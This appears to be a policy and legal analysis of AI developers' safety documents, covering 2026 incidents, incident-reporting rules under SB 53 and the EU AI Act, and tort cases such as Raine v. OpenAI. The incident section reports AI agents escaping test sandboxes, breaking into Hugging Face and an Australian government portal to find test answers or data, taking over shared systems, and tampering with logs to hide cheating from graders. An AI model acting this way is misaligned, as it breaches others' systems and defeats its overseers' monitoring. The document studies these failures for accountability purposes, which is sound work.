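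No court or regulator has adopted Anthropic's new position as a legal standard, so the rewrite is not an example of legal endogeneity. It may not have changed the company's duties under SB 53 either, since Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. But it could still influence the law indirectly. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they take account of industry best practice, and two leading developers now make some of their safety decisions depend on what their rivals do. If an official or judge treated that as normal care, the industry would have helped to lower the standard that applies to it. Anthropic's top score of 34 per cent in the study by Stelling and colleagues was for the policy it has since replaced.

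## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about written safety processes?

In 2026, some of the work AI developers do before releasing a model itself caused harm. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating software on their own, escaped the environments where OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing them and entered other organisations' computers without permission. The two companies have disclosed enough about three cases to compare what they had written down with what happened.

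| Case | Intrusion | Developer identified its model's role | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of the three organisations |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

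While taking a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI believes the agents were looking for the test's answers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only for models at the next level, "Critical". The model behind most of the intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so conditions on release offered little protection. OpenAI also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, a network-monitoring tool, and an isolated test environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. It had switched off the safeguards used in its products to measure everything the models could do.

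OpenAI's technical report, released on 26 August, describes several weeks of warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents through a shared system. On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared system crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they had found and informed the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet by another route, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

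Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on 19 July, but this one was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. The next day investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

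Engineers investigated the alerts and, on 5 July, acted within hours. But the staff apparently had no rule about which kinds of behaviour by an agent should stop a test. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents. Its new protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate and who decides whether to pause, which suggests that the old plan left both unclear.

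OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and all training and use of the prototype by 25 July. It also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert from this monitoring is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. An inspector could check the logs to see whether they do. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but monitoring is harder to design for attacks that haven't happened yet.

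Accounts still differ on how avoidable the intrusion was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible test questions that led persistent agents to look for other ways to succeed. Part of this explanation is well supported. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

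But OpenAI also found that one of the prototype's training runs had rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that the agents did so more often as the run went on. Ordinary training therefore partly caused the agents' behaviour, which makes the incident harder to regard as a fluke.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on 23 July the company began to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. At one, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

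The instructions for these tests wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic had misunderstood its arrangements with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, and neither firm had noticed that the connection was open. Anthropic had also published a system card for Mythos 5, one of the models involved, which included results from other cybersecurity tests. Such results show what a model can do, but readers have to trust that the tests stayed contained.

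Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If an auditor had read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the six would have been:

1 − (1 − 1,000 / 141,006)^6 ≈ 4 per cent

Anthropic found the incidents because it knew from OpenAI's announcement what to look for. Trying to open a web page from inside the test environment might have revealed the open connection before any test began. Anthropic accepts that careful checks of this kind, or live monitoring, would have helped.

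Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began and published its account on 30 July. It promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and to check its suppliers more rigorously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training.

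Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the Claude models had broken out of an isolated environment. Anthropic says the models used a path that was already open, and that the episode was closer to an operational failure than to a failure of their training. The distinction matters because checking the network would fix an operational failure, while a badly trained model might cause trouble elsewhere.

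According to Anthropic's own evidence, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that one company was real in all four runs that affected it, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that one of its planned steps would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better. It was in talks with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about an independent review that would give METR access to all the transcripts.

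### The Medicare statistics portal

The intrusion in Australia happened before the one at Hugging Face, but OpenAI discovered it later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for national health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

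After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of past training and test runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the message about 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office and the government's cybersecurity officials heard about it.

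Australia therefore waited 83 days for the email. For roughly the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, but for at least the last 29 it knew and had not told the people affected.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he explained that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". If so, OpenAI had an incident response plan but no settled rule about whom to tell or how soon.

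Kwon said OpenAI would now notify those affected at once, even if it did not yet understand what had happened. He also said it told the government of New South Wales within 48 hours about another intrusion, because it now monitored training in real time. That notification is the best sign in the three cases that a revised process changed what a company did, although it is only one example and OpenAI reported it itself.

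Accounts differ on how far the agent got. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that it reached three government websites. *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents, cites a Guardian report that the agent reached Services Australia's data and three other systems.

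It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law. HeadTopics states that the agent did not breach any current law, but the Australian Federal Police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, which does not establish that the access was lawful.

### What developers had to report

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a general deadline of 72 hours.

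California's definition covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

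Applying this to the three cases requires inference. The Hugging Face intrusion is the most likely to count. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and some tried to tamper with their own logs to hide cheating from the software that graded them. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. But OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, and its lawyers could argue that breaking through a barrier is not deception.

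The reporting deadline would also depend on the date of discovery. OpenAI discovered the agents' takeover of the shared system on 5 July, so if the takeover already counted, OpenAI had to report it by 20 July. If the period began when OpenAI learned of the takeover's link to Hugging Face, the deadline was 4 August.

The other two cases probably fall outside California's definition. Claude used an open connection on the understanding that it was in a simulation, and the published accounts of the Medicare intrusion describe no injuries and no deception of OpenAI. Even if the Medicare case had counted, SB 53 would have required a report to California but not to Services Australia.

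The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines that run from when the company learns its model was involved. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

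Authors at LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, have argued that the act's definition of a serious incident fits models poorly. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a listed harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. This suits a medical device that injures a patient, but it works less well for a model that escapes from a test and is caught before it does much damage, which a regulator would badly want to know about. Cybersecurity breaches are not on the list, even though the code sets a deadline for reporting them.

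Under the code, the Hugging Face case looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report it. Under the act alone, an official might have to argue that stealing code and passwords was serious harm to property. OpenAI could reply that its prototype was never on the European market, but the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model it sold. Anthropic's incidents raise similar questions, and the deadline for reporting them would have been 29 July if the code applied. For the Medicare incident, the deadline would have been 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email, but a minor breach in Australia may not count as serious. These conclusions are inferred from the wording of the act and the code.

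These deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they could have shortened the 29-day delay after OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion, but not the 54 days before the discovery. They also give companies some reason not to search their logs, because the deadline doesn't start until they find something. Coglianese and Lazer identified the same incentive in rules that require firms to look for their own hazards. Australia may try to offset this incentive by giving companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics.

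### Did the written processes help?

On one reading, the incidents show that safety documents did not make anyone safe. An inspector who visited OpenAI in early June could have seen a real incident response plan, monitoring tool, safety advisory group and board safety committee. By then an internal team had noticed agents on the internet, and the Medicare intrusion was about two weeks away. The documents would have given the inspector little reason to expect that intrusion or the attack on Hugging Face.

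On the other reading, the companies' processes deserve more credit. Both companies searched very many old runs, suspended profitable or scientifically useful work, and published details that embarrassed them. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests within a day of starting its search. A company that wanted only to appear safe would have had good reason to avoid these steps.

The second reading is right about what happened after 20 July, but it explains less about the months before. The companies' processes were better at investigating known failures than at noticing new ones. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion while following up the attack on Hugging Face. Much therefore depended on Hugging Face catching an intruder. Without that, OpenAI's alert of 19 July would probably still have exposed some of its agents' activity,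 but Anthropic might have kept running tests with an open connection for much longer.

The most useful documents were the stored transcripts and logs, because they showed what an agent did rather than what staff planned to do. Without logs, neither company could have reconstructed events from months earlier. A regulator deciding which records a developer must keep would learn more from transcripts and logs than from a longer incident plan.

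Officials could also end up punishing the companies that looked for incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. A developer that has never searched its logs will have no incidents to disclose, so a clean history means little unless an official knows how thoroughly the company searched. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none. That is better evidence than a statement that the company knows of no breaches, though it still depends on Anthropic's own search.

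### What officials asked for

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the intrusion in September. Both the commission and the Senate usually investigate by demanding documents and testimony. These could establish what OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June, but finding out whether the rebuilt environment can contain an agent would require a technical test.

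Australia's parliament also relied mainly on testimony and documents. Its inquiry questioned executives from several AI companies, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. The government released the emails and messages that revealed the delays on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They are good evidence of who knew about the breach and when, but they come from the government's side and cannot show why OpenAI's safeguards failed.

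The government's own "rapid review" instead examined "Australian Government arrangements" for an AI-driven cyber incident, as the full title of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* indicates. The department ran the review with other agencies, including the Australian AI Safety Institute. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings.

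Some reports made the review's recommendations sound firmer than they were. The Express Tribune ran a Reuters report headlined *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did promise mandatory rules. But the recommendation, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". HeadTopics lists a new criminal offence among the recommendations, but the review asked officials to explore one. The offence would apply to a developer that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm, so a court would have to decide which steps were reasonable.

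Australia's planned AI legislation may require more than documentation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties". The government is considering whether to require developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation of their models. It intends to introduce a bill in 2027.

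The European Commission can already test general-purpose models. In cases like these, it could ask for the incident report and the logs, then test whether the model still breaks out when given an impossible task.

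## How do courts weigh a developer's safety process after harm?

In an injury lawsuit, a court examines a developer's safety process after the harm has occurred. Suppose a company's written policy requires staff to ask each new chatbot 1,000 questions about medicines before release, and the chatbot must answer at least 990 safely. A new chatbot passes with 996 safe answers. A few months later, near the end of a three-hour conversation, it tells a man that he can double his dose of a painkiller. He does so, damages his liver and sues. The company followed its policy exactly, but the policy required staff to test only single questions, not long conversations.

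### Negligence and the company that followed its policy

If the man claims negligence, the jury must decide whether a reasonably careful company would have done more. The company can offer its policy, its test results and evidence that its competitors test the same way. All of this is evidence of care, but American courts do not let an industry set its own legal standard.

The best-known authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The crews would have heard a warning if they had had working radio receivers, but few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs' owner at fault, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. The man can likewise argue that developers are at fault for testing with single questions, even if all of them do it.

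In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when:

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss, which is the probability of an accident without the precaution multiplied by the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a second program that checks every answer about medicines would cost $400,000 a year and prevent nearly all injuries from those answers. Without it, the company faces a 50 per cent chance each year of an injury costing $3 million. The expected loss is $1.5 million a year, so omitting the program is negligent, whether or not the company's safety policy mentions it. Juries rarely have such exact figures, but the comparison shows how a company can follow its own policy and still be negligent.

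The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often consult, treats compliance with custom or a statute as evidence of care that does not rule out negligence. In many states, however, violating a statute establishes negligence, or at least creates a presumption of it, if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four suits against OpenAI that use this argument, based on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A plaintiff might try the same argument against a developer that violates SB 53 by breaking its published framework. The developer could reply that SB 53 is about catastrophes, not injuries to one person.

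Courts treat doctors differently, letting customary medical practice define the standard of care in most malpractice cases, so a doctor who followed it usually wins. Developers would benefit from a similar rule, but AI testing has no comparably settled professional practice for a court to adopt.

### Product liability and the design of the chatbot

The man can also claim that the chatbot was a defective product. Strict product liability depends on what the company sold, not how carefully it behaved, so a good test score does not excuse a dangerous design. The distinction is smaller in practice, because the *Restatement*'s test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The court would therefore again consider the second program and its cost.

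California's Supreme Court set out two tests for defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the man shows that the design caused his injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. To do that, it will probably need records of why it rejected the second program, so its safety process becomes relevant as evidence about the product.

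States disagree about how much of this evidence a jury may hear. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the California Supreme Court declined to exclude all evidence of industry custom from such cases, because it may bear on the balance of risks and benefits. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was stricter in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), upholding a decision to keep a scaffold maker's compliance with industry standards from the jury. A developer that met a recognised AI safety standard might therefore be able to tell a jury so in California but not in Pennsylvania.

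A claim that the company failed to warn users depends more on what it knew or could have discovered. If an employee had already reported that the chatbot's advice got worse in long conversations, that report could matter more than the 1,000 test questions.

### When a company's own documents help the other side

If the policy had instead required tests of long conversations, and a manager had skipped them to meet the launch date, the policy would help the injured man's case. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider a police department's own driving rules after a collision, because an employer's safety rules are some indication of what careful conduct requires. The rules were not conclusive, since an organisation may require more of its staff than the law does.

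Virginia courts have long excluded a company's private rules when a plaintiff offers them to prove the standard of care. One argument for this is that a company with strict rules would otherwise be worse off in court than a company with none. This is partly right, because precise commitments are easier to break, as they are under SB 53. But a company with no rules still has to persuade a jury that its testing was enough.

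Documents can also prove that a company knew about a danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank could leak in a rear collision, and there was evidence that managers had decided against inexpensive fixes. Without those records, it would have been much harder for the plaintiffs to show that Ford had knowingly accepted the risk.

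In an experiment that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to favour larger punitive awards against a carmaker that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Such reactions give companies a reason to write less, and a lawyer who knows this may tell engineers to discuss problems by phone. The experiment did not measure how often companies actually stop writing things down.

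The law offers only limited protection for candour. A federal rule prevents a plaintiff from using later improvements to prove negligence or a defect, so in federal court the company could start testing long conversations after the accident without the change being used to prove fault. California's version of the rule applies to negligence, but in 1974 the state's Supreme Court declined to extend it to strict product liability. Some companies have also asked courts to recognise a privilege for internal safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to recognise one for a cruise line's routine reviews, reasoning that companies have many other reasons to conduct them.

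A developer that never tests long conversations can still be held liable, because negligence and failure to warn both cover dangers that the company should have discovered. Avoiding testing mainly prevents evidence of actual knowledge, which matters most for punitive damages, so the fear of liability is most likely to discourage candour where the damages could be largest.

### What directors must be able to show

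Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee its safety. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the leading decision is *In re Caremark* (1996). The state's Supreme Court explained in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors are liable if they completely failed to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. The shareholders must show bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

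*Stone* shows how far a written system can protect directors. A bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because an outside consultant's report described a reasonable compliance system that gave the board regular information. Although the system had failed, the court would not treat the bad outcome as proof that the directors had acted in bad faith.

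The directors of Blue Bell Creameries fared worse in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people died after eating the company's ice cream, which was contaminated with *Listeria*. The company had safety manuals, and government inspectors and outside auditors had visited its plants. But according to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for food safety, managers were not required to give the board safety reports, and the board's minutes recorded no regular discussion of food safety. Managers had allegedly received positive tests for *Listeria* without telling the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit continue because the company's compliance with food regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

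A Delaware judge reached a similar conclusion in the Boeing shareholder suit in 2021, after the 737 MAX crashes. The shareholders alleged that no board committee oversaw aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss safety regularly, and that managers chose for themselves what to report. At that stage, the judge had to accept well-founded allegations as true and did not decide whether they were. The directors settled without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid the $237.5 million. The settlement also required Boeing to add a director with aviation safety experience.

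These judges looked beyond the company's manuals and asked whether it had a regular way to report problems to the directors, and whether the minutes showed that the directors discussed them. In the chatbot example, a director would want to show that the board scheduled reviews of safety tests and received the employee's warning about long conversations. But the judges did not ask whether the reporting system made the product safer, so a board that meets every quarter to hear a reassuring presentation may well satisfy them. Because any damages go to the company, this kind of suit does little for the injured man.

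### Three AI cases

| Case | What has happened | Who has judged the safety process | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Ruling in May 2025 that most claims could proceed | Nobody | Settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Complaint and answer filed | Nobody yet | Pending |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Jury verdict in August 2025 | A jury, without giving reasons | On appeal |

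### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become harmfully dependent on Character Technologies' chatbots, which play fictional characters. The company announced new safeguards around the time of the lawsuit, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line. But its motion to dismiss relied on legal arguments, chiefly that the chatbot was a service and that free-speech law protected its output.

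The judge rejected most of the request in May 2025. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, she tied the product claims to alleged faults in the app, such as the lack of age confirmation, and not to the ideas its characters expressed. She was also not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she ruled that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for the defence, says the question remained open. Both have a point, since she treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but only in deciding whether the case could go forward. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before anyone had tested the company's safeguards as evidence.

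### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, relies unusually heavily on OpenAI's own safety documents. Its allegations have not been proven.

The family's main target is the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. According to the complaint, guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse content that promoted self-harm. The Model Spec of May 2024 instead told it to make distressed users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI allegedly moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. The family therefore treats the Model Spec as part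 of the defective design. On that theory, showing that ChatGPT followed it would be no defence.

The same rules also instructed ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support and to offer crisis resources, and the 2025 version prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The complaint quotes ChatGPT offering to help Adam write a suicide note, which seems to break that last rule. A jury may therefore have to decide whether the rules were at fault or the model failed to follow them. The complaint alleges that the rules were at fault because they contradicted each other.

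The family also alleges that OpenAI departed from its process. They say OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to launch it the day before a Google event. They also claim that the Preparedness Framework required extensive outside evaluation of high-risk systems. Much of this comes from press reports and former employees, whom OpenAI's lawyers have not yet been able to question before a jury.

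GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on handling requests for self-harm instructions in tests using single prompts, but 73.5 per cent in tests using longer conversations, which OpenAI published in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. Based on these scores, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single prompts. That would be a serious weakness in a product people use for hours. However, the 73.5 per cent score may not reflect ordinary use, because OpenAI may have chosen difficult conversations for the test. OpenAI has separately acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

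OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer, it says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also blames his "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT (quoted in PC Gamer), because its terms prohibit using the product for self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

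The conversation logs will probably matter more than any policy. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. These allegations can be true even if ChatGPT gave him more than 100 referrals. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the transcripts to the court under seal.

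After the family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which the plaintiffs call superficial in their complaint. California only partly protects defendants from having later improvements used against them, so the jury might hear about the controls on the question of strict liability but not as proof of negligence.

The California courts combined *Raine* with 11 similar cases in February 2026. In May, National Law Review noted that it was still unsettled whether ChatGPT was a product, since OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings. The families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits elsewhere that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October.

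### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in the Florida Keys with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that Autopilot was safe because the driver remained in charge. It told drivers to stay attentive, and Autopilot warned them when they did not keep their hands on the wheel. The company also pointed out that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of his speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

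In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's warnings did not protect it from liability, but jurors do not publish their reasoning, so nobody can tell how much weight they gave the warnings. They presumably gave considerable weight to McGee's conduct, since they assigned Tesla only a third of the responsibility.

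Data from the car was also important. *The Washington Post* reported after the trial that Tesla had said it did not have certain crash data, and that an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered it. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made mistakes but had not meant to hide anything. Unlike a warning in a manual, this data could show what the system had done, as the logs could in the incidents of 2026.

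Tesla has appealed. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported it in a July brief. They argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation, and that Florida law limits such awards to three times the compensation. If the limit applied to Tesla's share, the total would fall to about $172 million:

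3 × $43 million = $129 million in punitive damages

$129 million + $43 million = $172 million

On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict, blaming the recklessness of the driver, McGee (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs' side answers that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal could still reduce or eliminate the award.

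### Have judges deferred to AI safety documents?

None of these cases yet shows judicial deference in Edelman's sense. The judge in *Garcia* did not treat the company's safeguards as proof of care, no court has weighed OpenAI's process in *Raine*, and the jury in *Benavides* found against Tesla despite its warnings. But one verdict and one preliminary ruling are too few to establish how courts will behave, and in the employment cases deference became common only after employers' structures had spread.

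Deference is harder to detect in jury trials, and perhaps less likely. Krieger and colleagues could study judges because judges write opinions, but a jury that trusted an impressive audit report would leave no explanation. Jurors are probably also susceptible to the illusion of fairness that Kaiser and colleagues found. But opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to attack the document at trial, and they can call the employees who wrote it as witnesses.

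A visible injury also makes it harder to accept a policy at face value. Liver damage is easier to establish than discrimination in a dismissal. Jurors may even make the opposite mistake and treat a reasonable process as careless because they know that harm followed. Psychological harm is a weaker check on a policy. According to Mondaq, a federal judge dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings in December 2025 because New York product liability law requires physical injury. Even after a death, the family may struggle to prove that the chatbot caused it.

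The rule for summary judgment is the same as in discrimination cases, but it tends to produce different results. An employee claiming discrimination must offer evidence of a hidden motive, and a judge can easily find too little of it. A jury normally decides whether a company took reasonable care, unless the answer is obvious, so a policy by itself should seldom end the case. A developer can still win early on a legal point, for example if a court decides that its chatbot is a service rather than a product. The court would then not have deferred to the developer's safety process or examined it under product liability law.

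An injured person can have experts test the product itself. An engineer could hold thousands of long conversations with the painkiller chatbot and measure how often its advice became dangerous, whereas nobody can rerun a manager's decision to dismiss someone. But the expert needs access to the version that caused the injury, which the company may have replaced, and testing can cost more than a modest claim is worth. Experts can also bring the industry's idea of safety into court. If an engineer testifies that careful developers buy a certain audit, and the defendant bought one, jurors may accept the audit as care without learning what it examined. SB 813 makes such audits relevant evidence.

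Social media litigation suggests that juries will look past company policies when lawyers focus on design. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child, and that a California judge refused in June 2026 to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the child regardless of the app's content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

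Settlements could weaken this scrutiny. When a case like *Garcia* settles, no court decides whether the safeguards were good enough, and other developers learn only that a lawsuit can be expensive. Courts are more likely to start deferring to a developer's safety process when they consider punitive damages, because a written policy can help show good faith, as the Supreme Court allowed employers to argue in *Kolstad*. They could also do so in shareholder suits, where judges ask whether the board had a working system for receiving safety reports, not whether the product was safe.

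## When does a safety document deserve weight?

The value of a safety document as evidence depends on how much more often safe companies can produce it than unsafe ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, turns this idea into a calculation:

odds of safety after = odds of safety before × P(document | safe) / P(document | unsafe)

Here P(document | safe) is the share of safe companies that could produce the document, and P(document | unsafe) is the share of unsafe companies that could. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, even a long, well-written document gives an official no evidence about whether the company is safe.

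Suppose an official thinks a developer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the initial odds that it is safe are 1. The developer produces a written incident policy, which 95 per cent of safe companies and 80 per cent of unsafe ones could have produced. The odds rise to 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19, which is a probability of 1.19 / 2.19, or 54 per cent. If the developer had instead passed an audit that 90 per cent of safe companies and 20 per cent of unsafe ones pass, the odds would have risen to 4.5 and the probability to 82 per cent. The table also covers what the official would learn from a missing policy or a failed audit.

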